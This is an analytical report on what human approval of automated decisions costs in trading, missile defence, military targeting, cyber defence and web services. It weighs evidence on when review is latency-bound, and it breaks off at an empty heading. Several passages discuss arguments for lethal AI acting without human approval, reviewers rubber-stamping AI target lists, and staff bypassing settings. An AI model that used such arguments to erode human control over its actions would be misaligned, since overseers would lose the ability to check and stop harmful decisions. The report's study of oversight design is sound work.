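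The fastest firms had only a small advantage in posting quotes. When racers took their quotes, the six fastest firms lost 1.70 basis points and all other firms lost 1.93. Both groups made a small profit on quotes taken outside races. The slower group presumably used software too, so these figures can't measure the cost of human approval, but they suggest that most of what a slow firm gives up is the income from sniping. If each race was worth the average amount, the six fastest firms shared about £49 million a year in the UK, before equipment costs.

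People still make the slower decisions. They choose the markets and signals, write and test the software, cap the size of its orders and switch it off when it goes wrong. Aquilina and colleagues list microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges among the things firms pay for to win races, but they say skilled people may be the most important. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this division of work in fast fields. However, these people are on the loop, supervising the software without approving each order, so a bad order can do its damage before anyone sees it.

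### Changing the rules of the race

Since the exchange's own rules produce the race, different rules could end it. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trade them all at a single price. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would gain from that lead only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. In comments to the US futures regulator, they added that batching should also make markets less prone to sudden, brief crashes.

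Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent, or by 7 to 42 per cent depending on how they define a race. They divide the 0.53 basis points by the average spread, which is a little over 3 basis points. The 17 per cent figure is a prediction from the model, and no exchange tried the auctions for the study.

A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange briefly delays certain orders. In 2016 the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed delaying orders that take quotes, to give the owner of an out-of-date quote time to cancel it. Aquilina and colleagues cite five such proposals from 2015 to 2019 but report no results from any of them, and they found no broad agreement among regulators about what to do.

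Economists disagree about how harmful the race is. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) contrasts the arms-race argument with work by Jovanovic and Menkveld, who argue that fast traders can correct their quotes sooner, lose less to better-informed traders and are therefore more willing to trade. Both effects can be real, and batch auctions are meant to keep the benefit while removing the waste. Exchanges have little reason to help remove it, because many of them earn money by selling fast access, as the blog Market Designer (2019) notes in introducing a paper by Budish, Lee and Shim.

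Even with batch auctions, a tenth of a second is too short for a person to approve each order, but the auctions could greatly reduce the money a firm loses by being slow. Suppose a reviewer at firm A takes a minute to approve the change to its $500.01 offer. Under today's rules, the first sniper buys the shares at $500.01. In an auction, firms B to E would bid for the same 100 shares, and each would gain by outbidding the others until the price approached $500.10. Since everyone trades at a single price, A would receive close to full value for its out-of-date offer, provided at least two rivals wanted it.

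## Engagement times in missile defence and targeting

A missile-defence crew must launch its interceptor early enough to meet the incoming missile, and approval after that point is useless. Nobody can extend this deadline by changing the rules, as an exchange could by adopting batch auctions. The deadline is also the same whether or not the attacker uses human review, because the time spent deciding to launch a missile does not affect how fast it flies.

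### How much time is left for a person

Israel's Home Front Command, the military body that warns civilians, tells people within 10 km of Gaza to reach shelter from short-range rockets within 15 seconds and those 10 to 20 km away within 30, according to Israel National News. The Israeli Embassy in Cyprus' *You Have 15 Seconds to Take Cover, Run!* gives the same 15 seconds for communities next to Gaza and says the alert relies on the radar of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against such rockets. A defence crew has more time than these figures suggest, because the siren sounds after detection. For launches from Lebanon, that delay is 15 to 90 seconds, Israel National News reports.

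Armies keep most engagement times secret, but simple physics gives rough estimates. The time left for a person to decide is the total time available minus the time sensors need to find and track the missile, the interceptor's flight time, and a safety margin that keeps the interception away from the target. The figures below are calculated from assumed speeds and distances, and real systems will differ.

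| Threat | Total time | Detection and tracking | Interceptor flight and margin | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket fired from 5 km away | 32 s | 10 s | 15 s | 7 s |
| Supersonic missile skimming the sea towards a ship | 31 s | 10 s | 8 s | 13 s |
| Rocket fired from 10 km away | 45 s | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| Intercontinental missile, hit from orbit while its engines burn | 3 min | 1 min | 1 min 40 s | 20 s |
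| Ballistic missile with a 300 km range, seen by radar 100 km away | 82 s | 10 s | 27 s | 45 s |
| Subsonic missile skimming the sea towards a ship | 93 s | 10 s | 15 s | 68 s |
| Intercontinental missile, hit in space from the ground | 30 min | 5 min | 15 min | 10 min |

For the rockets and the 300 km missile, the flight time is √(2*R*/*g*), where *R* is the range and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, assuming a 45-degree launch and no air resistance. For the ship, the radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, so the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 km away. The subsonic missile travels at 300 metres a second and the supersonic one at 900. The ship's interceptor averages 600 metres a second and must hit either missile at least 3 km from the ship.

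Whether 20 seconds is enough depends on what the person has to find out. Reading a symbol on a screen and pressing a button takes a few seconds, and a rocket on a steep arc towards a town is hard to mistake for anything harmless. An object that flies like an aircraft is much harder to judge, since an officer may need to check flight schedules and call the pilot by radio, which can take minutes. The crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, faced this kind of problem. If review means an investigation, the decisions in the first four or five rows are therefore latency-bound, but some of them leave time for a quick glance.

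The commander may also want time for a second shot if the first one misses. Suppose the crew needs five seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit. Against the subsonic missile, keeping a second shot in reserve cuts the time a person has to decide from 68 seconds to 53. Against the supersonic missile, the first interceptor would have to launch when the missile was 30 km away, before the radar can detect it, so even a fully automatic ship gets only one shot.

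When missiles are fired together in a salvo, engagements again queue for approval. If an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each engagement, she can deal with four subsonic missiles in the 68 seconds available, and the fifth gets through. She could approve the whole group in one decision, which is much quicker, but she wouldn't have examined each track.

Better sensors can give officers far more time than faster reading can. A radar on an aircraft 5,000 metres up can detect the same subsonic missile about 300 km away, almost 17 minutes before it arrives. A navy that wants its officers to have time to think should therefore spend money on detecting missiles from further away.

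A defence that relies on orbiting interceptors needs more of them if a person must approve each shot. In the table, the approval and the interceptor's flight must both fit into the two minutes between tracking and the end of the missile's engine burn. An interceptor averaging 5 km a second could reach 600 km in that time, but only 500 km if someone spent 20 seconds approving the shot. The number needed in orbit is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the reach, so those 20 seconds would require about 44 per cent more interceptors. Under this simple model, a country can keep the approval by paying for more interceptors, at least until the review uses up most of the two minutes.

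### What people do in air-defence crews

The same weapon system often gives its crew more than one kind of control. In semi-automatic mode, an operator of Patriot, a US ground-based system, approves each engagement. In automatic mode, Patriot can fire at a missile unless an operator stops it. Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, has a similar range of settings. Its crew can also set in advance which kinds of track it may engage without a further order, for example by speed, height and direction.

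Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship at very short range, usually leaves its crew too little time to decide on each target. The crew decides when to put it in automatic mode, in which it searches, tracks and fires by itself until they stop it. Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land and leaves alone those heading for open ground, so fewer need an interceptor. Public accounts generally describe operators authorising launches but differ on how far the system can act without them.

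A veto may give a person little control when there are only seven seconds to use it. The choice of operating mode matters more, and officers can usually make it hours earlier, when they know whether an attack is likely and whether civilian aircraft are nearby. In automatic mode, the crew has effectively approved a class of engagements in advance, but conditions can change afterwards. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft partly because they trusted the system's classification.

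### Golden Dome

The United States is deciding how much human control to build into Golden Dome, its planned homeland missile shield, which is due to demonstrate interceptors in orbit by 2028. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in August 2026 that operators would be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". He expects them to choose more as a fight speeds up (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, 2026). In September he said that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime (Gopalaswamy and Dant, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, 2026).

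Others close to US missile defence have described the human role quite differently:

- Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, expects AI to "rapidly present options to decision-makers", which suggests that people would still choose, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026).
- Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that is also developing interceptors for the shield, spoke to Defense One (2025) of moving the person from in the loop to on the loop.
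- Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, wants to leave behind systems that depend on human-speed decisions, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* (2026).
- Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, said the system must decide without human input, as Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reported.

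Some of this disagreement may arise because people are discussing different layers of the shield. Ten minutes is enough for an officer to approve a ground-launched interceptor against an intercontinental missile, and perhaps to consult a superior. The orbital layer leaves about 20 seconds under favourable assumptions. Requiring approval would therefore hinder the orbital layer much more than the ground-launched one, so a single approval rule for the whole shield makes little sense.

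Gopalaswamy and Dant, who work in the industry and support the programme, accept that a person would have no time to decide on each orbital shot. They object that Guetlein has described a slider without settling who moves it. Someone has to judge that the threat has accelerated, and an enemy who learns what moves the slider could exploit it. A surprise attack is a particular problem for the plan because it would come while the system was still on its peacetime setting. An officer would have to recognise the attack and change the setting within the three minutes that the engines burn.

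One proposal is that Golden Dome copy Israel's Home Front Command, whose sirens can sound within seconds of a radar detection without human approval, because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is useful, but a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while an interceptor fired by mistake could destroy another country's satellite launch. There is also no comparable record of intercontinental missile attacks to rehearse against.

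Two of their other examples show that slow or absent action can have causes other than review delay. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their intent, and nobody had the authority to act. More automation would not have supplied that authority, and the base had more than two weeks to obtain it. In January 2024, a drone reached Tower 22, a base in Jordan, at the same time as a returning friendly drone and killed three US soldiers. The base fired no interceptor. Software might have told the two drones apart, but firing sooner without distinguishing them might have hit the friendly one.

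The US Army plans to define what operators do at each terminal before it adds AI to its own fire-control centres, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). This should show which tasks require judgement and which only involve passing on data.

### Attacks on ground targets

Attackers usually have more control over timing than defenders. A bridge or an ammunition depot will still be there tomorrow, so a lawyer and a commander can spend hours on the decision without losing the target. They have less time if the target is a mobile rocket launcher, which may drive away within minutes of firing, or if the aircraft overhead is about to run out of fuel.

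Software has shortened the work that comes before the decision. The Space Review describes a US military system that once only identified objects of interest and now also recommends weapons, cutting the time between sensing a target and attacking it from hours to minutes. As Amdahl's law implies, a ten-minute approval then makes up a much larger share of the total, so the reviewer looks like more of an obstacle. Those ten minutes still make no difference when the target is a depot, but they may let a launcher that is about to leave escape.

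The best-known claim about hurried approvals comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of an AI system called Lavender, which reportedly marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and "had zero added value as a human". Another said that 36,000 more targets were always waiting. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't check the reported review times.

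If the accounts are accurate, the 20-second reviews resulted from the volume of work and how much checking commanders wanted, not from a short decision window. Whether a man belongs to an armed group doesn't change within a minute, so analysts could check it days before a strike. His location may change quickly, but that is a separate check. At 20 seconds each, 36,000 reviews take one person 200 hours, or 25 working days. At 10 minutes each, they take 6,000 hours, which 30 people could finish in the same 25 days. An army can choose to provide those people, but in missile defence the rocket's flight time limits the review however many officers are available.

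Even the backlog may be a weaker explanation than it seems. The officer who described 20-second checks said he did dozens a day. Sixty checks at that rate take 20 minutes, so either other duties filled his day or nobody expected him to look longer. Reviewers also need to keep up only with the strikes the air force has the aircraft and bombs to carry out, not with everything the software proposes.

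### Whether faster command wins wars

Military writers have long argued that the side that observes, decides and acts faster will win, because the slower side is always responding to a situation that has already changed. US officials have applied the idea to AI. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, said that faster and better decisions could be decisive in a fight, but also that a person would always be responsible for the use of force.

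Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, argue that those two commitments will conflict. In an essay published in September 2024, they accept for the sake of argument that people judge some things better than machines. They deny that adding a person must therefore improve the result, because a good judge with no time may judge badly. Their argument has three steps:

1. Sensors, drones and networks will produce more decisions, and each will be more complex and more urgent.
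2. Decisions will pile up in front of the people who must approve them. Each delay will make the next recommendation more out of date, and drones that depend on one another will fall out of step.
3. People will find ways to clear the pile. They will approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the machine suggests, or change its settings without permission.

They say the result would be at best an "illusion of human control". They conclude, though they take no pleasure in it, that lethal AI that acts without human approval is probably inevitable.

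The third step is the most persuasive part of the essay, because overworked people in many jobs take shortcuts. The case that an army without human approval would win is weaker. Hill and Gerras support it with reasoning, a comedy scene about a chocolate factory and two of the Lavender quotations, but they give no example of a battle that an army lost because someone waited for approval. The chocolate scene also works partly against them, because the two workers who can't wrap sweets fast enough are on a conveyor belt that their own supervisor has ordered to speed up. The enemy sets the pace in air defence, but in a bombing campaign the attacker's own software and commanders set much of it and can slow it down.

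Hill and Gerras add that a machine designed to limit human risk might choose more compassionately than a person advised by a machine. They cite an experiment in which people judged job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. This is a reason to worry about how reviewers see the people on an AI-generated list, but a hiring experiment is weak evidence about soldiers and doesn't test what a machine would do alone.

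In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, makes the main opposing argument, that speed displaces judgement before anyone is asked to approve a target. If software shows a commander one building and filters out the others, she can approve or refuse it, but she can't choose a better target that she never sees. Giving her more time would not fix this. The software would have to show her alternatives and its own uncertainty.

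Talbert also doubts that a faster attack is always better. He cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons and the attacking side lost about half its forces, though he warns that the details are limited. In a hypothetical case, an army that fires at 100 targets a day, half of them decoys, hits 50 real ones. If review cuts this to 60 targets but nine in ten are real, the army hits 54 and uses 40 fewer missiles. Without decoys, the faster army would hit 100 real targets and the slower one 60.

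*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes wargames at the Army War College. In July 2025, a team used an AI system called Donovan to draft a plan. The draft ignored limits on resources, but it looked sound and the team built on it. When the players noticed the flaw half an hour into the game, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the mistake. The fast draft may have lost the team more time than it saved, but this is one team in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It also concerns planning with a language model, so it is weak evidence about approving an interceptor in 20 seconds.

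Neither side of this argument has evidence comparable to the London Stock Exchange's records. Such evidence would be hard to collect because armies differ in many ways besides speed, and a commander can't easily know what would have happened if an order had gone out ten minutes earlier.

The two sides are closer on missile defence. Talbert accepts that machines may have to act faster than people against missiles and drone swarms, but wants deliberate delay in planned strikes, where mistakes can widen a war or break the law. He proposes that the person who finds a target should not be the one who approves the attack, that software should hide its confidence score until an analyst has recorded a first judgement, and that whoever authorises a strike should give a one-sentence reason. He admits that these steps take staff and time, and that people under pressure may treat them as a formality.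 Saying one sentence takes perhaps 10 seconds, which matters little for a strike planned the day before but is longer than a person has to decide when a rocket is fired from 5 km away.

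## Incident data on cyber attack and response

A missile-defence crew has to act within one interval, the missile's flight time. A cyber attack involves at least five intervals, and people who argue about human review often use a figure for one as evidence about another. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in. CrowdStrike (2026), whose software watches customers' computers for signs of attack, published timings for the intrusions it saw in 2025. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts the software flaws that VulnCheck, a security data company, added between January and June to its list of flaws used in real attacks. The Zero Day Clock, a public website, tracks how soon attackers use a flaw after its publication, and its *Methodology* gives the yearly averages.

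| Interval | Latest figure | Who measured it, and on which cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of a flaw to its first known use in an attack | Mean of −7 days in 2025 (estimate) | Mandiant and Google's threat analysts, on exploited flaws, counted from the release of the patch |
| The same | Median of 0 days, mean of 21 days for 2025 | Zero Day Clock, on 483 exploited flaws numbered in 2025 |
| The same | Median of 80 days in the first half of 2026 | VulnCheck, on 495 newly listed flaws of any age |
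| First access to hand-off between criminal groups | Median of 22 seconds in 2025, over 8 hours in 2022 | Mandiant, on investigations that involved a hand-off |
| First access to spread to another machine | Average of 29 minutes in 2025, fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike, on intrusions by criminals |
| Intrusion to detection | Median of 14 days in 2025, 11 in 2024 | Mandiant, on its investigations worldwide |
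| Detection to containment | No headline figure | Neither Mandiant nor CrowdStrike |

Review delay falls within the last interval, so the headline figures measure how fast attackers move but not how much time defenders lose waiting for human approval.

### What happens in 22 seconds

Many ransom attacks involve two criminal groups. One infects large numbers of computers, for example with fake browser updates. Its partner then moves through the victim's network, steals data and demands money.

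Mandiant attributes the drop in hand-off time to closer partnerships between criminal groups. Groups that infect machines used to sell their access on underground forums, but now they often install a partner's malware during the original infection. Scott Runnels, a consulting leader at Mandiant, told Cybersecurity Dive that this automatic installation is the hand-off. The 22 seconds is therefore roughly the time one program takes to install another. No criminal has to make a decision in that time, and the ransom group can return to the machine whenever it likes.

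Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which about 70 minutes passed between a fake-update infection and the ransom group's first hands-on activity. The group went on to destroy backups and encrypt the victim's servers. A ten-minute approval would have left about an hour to respond, if someone had noticed the infection. One case can't show what is typical, but Mandiant advises defenders to clean up the infection before hands-on activity begins, which assumes that such a gap exists.

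The 22-second figure also applies to only a small share of attacks. Mandiant found hand-offs in 9 per cent of its 2025 investigations, up from 4 per cent in 2022.

### Why the Zero Day Clock's averages disagree

Sergej Epp, security chief at the vendor Sysdig, created the Zero Day Clock. It starts from CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws, and keeps only flaws that attackers are known to have used. It then subtracts the date when the flaw's entry appeared in a US government database from the date of the first known attack. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reported the mean, which fell from nearly a year for 2021 to just over a day for 2026. The medians in the Clock's table of May 2026 look quite different:

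| Year of the flaw | Median (days) | Mean (days) | Exploited on or before publication | Flaws counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 273 |
| 2021 | 68 | 304 | 31% | 486 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | 620 |
| 2025 | 0 | 21 | 54% | 483 |
| 2026 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% | 44 |

A minority of slow cases explains the gap between the median and the mean. If attackers used three flaws on the day of publication, another after 5 days and another after 100, the median delay would be 0 days and the mean 21, the same as the Clock's figures for 2025. The Clock drops the most extreme 5 per cent at each end before averaging, but enough slow cases remain to keep the mean high. Neither average shows how likely attackers are to use a particular flaw, because the Clock covers only about 1.5 per cent of published flaws.

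Both averages can also fall without attackers getting faster. If attackers first use a 2026 flaw in 2028, the Clock can't count it yet, so the data for recent years contain mostly fast cases. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, puts the 2026 mean at −23 hours as of August. He accepts that an unfinished year lowers the average but wrongly argues that this can't make it negative. If attackers use one flaw 5 days before publication and another 300 days after, the mean is −5 days until the second attack happens and about 148 days afterward.

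The Zero Day Clock's figures for early years are probably too high. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a critique by someone who works on a rival database, points out that almost nobody tracked exploitation systematically in 2018. The US cyber agency CISA began its catalogue of exploited flaws only in November 2021, and the Clock uses the date a flaw entered that catalogue as one of its exploit dates. A flaw that attackers used in 2018 could therefore seem to have gone unexploited for three years, unless another source recorded an earlier date. The Clock fills some of these gaps with the dates on which exploit code appeared.

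Another objection in the critique is that the Clock starts from the CVE entry, which can appear well after a flaw becomes public. Suppose a researcher describes a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 10 March and the CVE entry appears on 20 March. The Clock would record −10 days and count the flaw as a zero-day, meaning one attacked no later than disclosure, although the attack came nine days after disclosure. The blogger's database lists 89 zero-days for 2024, while the Clock lists 320.

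Zero Day Clock's method and results have changed over time. An earlier version counted demonstration code posted online as an exploit. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gave the Clock's medians as 84 days for 2021 and 4 hours for 2024, while the May table lists 68 days and 12 hours.

VulnCheck supplies some of the Clock's data, yet its median of 80 days is far above zero. VulnCheck groups flaws by when they joined its list of exploited flaws, while the Clock groups them by the year in their CVE number. About 30 per cent of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were more than a year old, and the Clock would put those in earlier years. VulnCheck's median was down from 120 days in 2025. But the share of flaws exploited on or before publication also fell, from 28.9 to 23.4 per cent, and about 200 were exploited within 31 days, much as in 2024 and 2025.

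Attacks before a patch exists have probably become more common, since the mean time from patch to exploitation in Google's separate series fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025. The Clock's forecast of a one-minute average by 2028 has much weaker support, because it extends a curve that is probably too high at the start and too low at the end.

### The sellers' interest in speed

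Nearly everyone who publishes these numbers sells something that looks more necessary when attacks are fast. Mandiant sells investigations, and CrowdStrike and Sysdig sell security software. Gerlach's article ends with an advertisement for his company's tool. VulnCheck's conclusions are less alarming, but it also sells data on exploited flaws. The Clock's critic works on a competing product.

This interest affects which measurements get attention, though it doesn't make them false. The 22-second figure became a headline, while the 70-minute case and the 9 per cent share are harder to find. Errors can also make the threat look worse. CrowdStrike's press release stated that attackers exploited 42 per cent of vulnerabilities before disclosure, but its blog reported a 42 per cent rise in the number exploited before disclosure.

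Some of the sellers' statements go against their commercial interest. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant executive Kutscher (2026) writes that the company does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most still came from human and systemic failures. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for other flaws. Both sources' data end by June 2026, and attackers' use of AI may have changed since.

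### The argument that approval is a handicap

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes the case against routine human approval in cyber defence. AI can cut the time needed to notice and interpret an attack to almost nothing, but people still decide at human speed, so an adversary who lets software decide will act far sooner. AI tools now write patches for the flaws they find, and the author argues that sending each patch to a person can be "the step that ensures we lose". The author adds that people who can't check a machine's reasoning in the time available will approve whatever it proposes, so the review delays the defender without adding safety.

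Rather than full autonomy, the article argues for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and effects on one isolated system from effects that spread.

Its main evidence, the Zero Day Clock, is weak support for a claim about approval. Verizon's latest annual breach study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in that study, Tenable reports. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, according to Information Security Buzz. A ten-minute approval is less than 0.02 per cent of 43 days. Most of the delay comes from backlogs, testing and the fear of breaking something customers rely on.

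A ten-minute approval would hardly delay companies that patch quickly either. VulnCheck cites a CISA directive that recommends patching the most urgent flaws within three days, and ten minutes is about a quarter of 1 per cent of that. The window can be shorter, however. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), among flaws with public exploit code, 88 per cent of the exploitation that the company saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. Approval still fits easily into 48 hours if someone is available to give it.

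A mean of −7 days further weakens the argument about patches. If attackers use a flaw a week before its patch exists, approving the patch faster can't prevent those first attacks. The defender has to detect the intruder or isolate the vulnerable system instead.

The argument would be stronger if software could write, test and install patches within minutes. Approval would then take up much of the remaining time, as Amdahl's law implies, and thousands of machine-written patches could pile up waiting for a few reviewers. Resilient Cyber's newsletter describes automated repair as promising but says the patches still need testing and human judgement about whether they are safe to install.

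### What a ten-minute approval costs

An attacker who has been inside a network for the median time of two weeks gains about 0.05 per cent more time from a ten-minute wait for approval. The proportional gain is even smaller for spies and for North Koreans who get IT jobs under false identities, as both groups went undetected for a median of 122 days. Reacting quickly can do harm in such cases, because isolating one machine warns an intruder who may have access to others. Investigators therefore sometimes prefer to find every foothold and remove them all at once.

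A company can gain far more from earlier detection than from faster approval. Median time to detection was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion itself and 25 days when an outsider reported it. In 44 per cent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the criminals. Much of the damage had already happened by then, and faster approval could not have prevented it.

But the 14-day median can't show that fast containment is useless. If software isolates an infected laptop within seconds and ends the attack, the company doesn't call Mandiant. Mandiant mostly investigates attacks that early containment did not stop, so its data omit many of the cases in which speed helped most. The median also fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, before its recent rise, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026*.

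For those early detections, the better guide is CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, the average time before a criminal moves to another machine. It was roughly 48 minutes a year earlier. Suppose that intruders take 29 minutes on average and are equally likely to spread in any minute, however long they have been inside. The chance that an intruder spreads while an approval is pending would be:

| Review delay | Chance of spread during the delay |
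|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 29% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 2 hours | 98% |

The figures are only illustrative, because CrowdStrike's average does not show how much intruders vary, but they show why the wait for a reviewer matters. The ten-minute figure assumes that someone is on duty, and an analyst woken at three in the morning may take much longer.

Some attacks move too fast for human approval. A criminal group that CrowdStrike calls Snarky Spider went from taking over an employee's account to stealing data in under five minutes. It didn't need to spread to other machines, because the account already gave access to the company's online files. An analyst who needs five minutes to check an alert could handle the average intrusion in time, but not this one or the 27-second case. Nobody can tell from an early alert how fast the attack will be, so a company that wants to stop the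 fast ones has to treat early alerts as latency-bound.

### Which responses can wait

The best actions to automate are those that help only if taken within minutes and are easy to undo. Isolating a laptop, for example, cuts it off from everything except the security team, who can reconnect it with a click.

| Response | Harm if the software is wrong | When it helps | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | One person can't work for a while | Seconds to minutes | None beforehand, checked afterwards |
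| Suspend an account or login session | One person loses access | Seconds to minutes | None beforehand, checked afterwards |
| Cut off a hospital or factory server | A service stops for many people | Minutes | Someone on duty, or a response plan approved in advance |
| Install a patch | Other software may stop working | Hours to days | Before installation |
| Rebuild machines after an attack | Loss of data or evidence | Days | Before work starts |

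The more harm a wrong isolation would do, the more likely an attack should be before software acts without human approval. Suppose an intruder who spreads costs the company $500,000, a ten-minute wait for approval gives the intruder the 29 per cent chance of spreading shown in the table above, and the reviewer always judges correctly. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $100 in lost work, automatic isolation is cheaper than waiting even when only one alert in about 1,450 is real. If wrongly cutting off a hospital's records server costs $50,000, just over one alert in four has to be real. The same software could reasonably isolate the laptop on its own but need a person's approval to cut off the server.

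That calculation leaves out attackers who learn how the software works. They could set off an alert to make a company shut down its own server, which is another reason to keep a person involved where isolation does serious harm.

Automatic action also depends on filtering out nearly all warnings, because a company that isolated a machine for every warning would soon have no working machines. CrowdStrike's analysts and software sift about 14 million possible leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or one for roughly every 140,000 leads.

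### When automatic responses go wrong

Security software has damaged healthy computers several times. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus program caused it to mistake a file essential to Windows XP for a virus and remove it. Computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections, and hospitals in Rhode Island postponed some operations. In January 2023 an update to Microsoft Defender caused it to delete program shortcuts from users' Start menus and taskbars. Microsoft published a script to help customers restore them.

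Each removal was the kind of small action that seems safe to automate. The damage came from repeating the same mistake on thousands of machines within hours. A company could reduce that risk by letting the software isolate, say, twenty machines an hour and requiring a person's approval for more. A fast-spreading attack would also hit that cap, so the person would have to be available quickly.

These cases can't show how often automatic responses go wrong. The headline figures from Mandiant and CrowdStrike measure how fast attackers move, not how many healthy machines security tools isolate, so a buyer can't easily compare the risk of responding too slowly with the risk of isolating healthy machines.

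The largest failure came from a CrowdStrike update, not a mistaken response to an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company sent Windows computers a file meant to help its software recognise newly observed attack methods. The file made the software read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them one by one. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

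CrowdStrike traced the crash to a file that used 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. A fault in the company's checking tool let the file through. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, but sent small files like this one to all customers at once to protect them quickly.

A short delay would have done far more good than harm. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The other customers would have received one new set of detection rules an hour later, while keeping the rest of their protection. CrowdStrike afterwards promised staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive such files. One person can review a staged release by checking whether the first group is still running before approving the rest, without examining each computer.

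## Experiments and field studies of delay in ordinary business

For most firms, losses from delay depend on how long customers will wait. Website operators can measure these losses unusually well, because they can slow service for randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. Shops, warehouses and lenders can rarely run such experiments, so researchers look for changes in speed that happened for other reasons. The weakest studies compare fast responses with slow ones, leaving researchers to guess what else differed between them.

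### Slowing down a search engine

*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes tests in which Google's servers delayed search results by a fraction of a second for one group of users, while a control group got results at normal speed.

| Delay added | Length of test | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 4 weeks | None reported |
| 100 milliseconds | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
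| 200 milliseconds | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| 400 milliseconds | 6 weeks | −0.59% |

The drop in searches grew during Google's tests. With a 400-millisecond delay, searches were 0.44 per cent below the control group's in the first three weeks and 0.74 per cent below in the last three. After Google removed the delay, these users still searched 0.21 per cent less over the next five weeks. People seem to adjust their habits slowly, so a short test may understate the effect of a permanent delay.

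*Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports a two-week test that slowed Microsoft's search engine, Bing, by 100 milliseconds for a tenth of users and by 250 milliseconds for another tenth. The longer delay reduced revenue by about 1.5 per cent, or 0.6 per cent for every 100 milliseconds. At that rate, an engineer who made the servers 10 milliseconds faster would more than cover the cost of their employment for a year.

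The results are reliable for delays of this size, since a great many users were assigned at random. But extending them to human review would be a mistake. At 0.6 per cent per 100 milliseconds, a ten-minute delay would cost 3,600 per cent of revenue, which is impossible. Losses stop growing in proportion to the delay long before that. An earlier Bing test found that one second cost 2.8 per cent of revenue and two seconds cost 4.3 per cent, according to WPO Stats, a collection of such results. The 0.6 per cent rate would have predicted 12 per cent for two seconds, although Bing and its users also changed between the tests. *Need for Speed*, a study of delays on shopping websites, also finds that customers become less sensitive to further slowdowns as a site gets slower.

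### The Amazon figure

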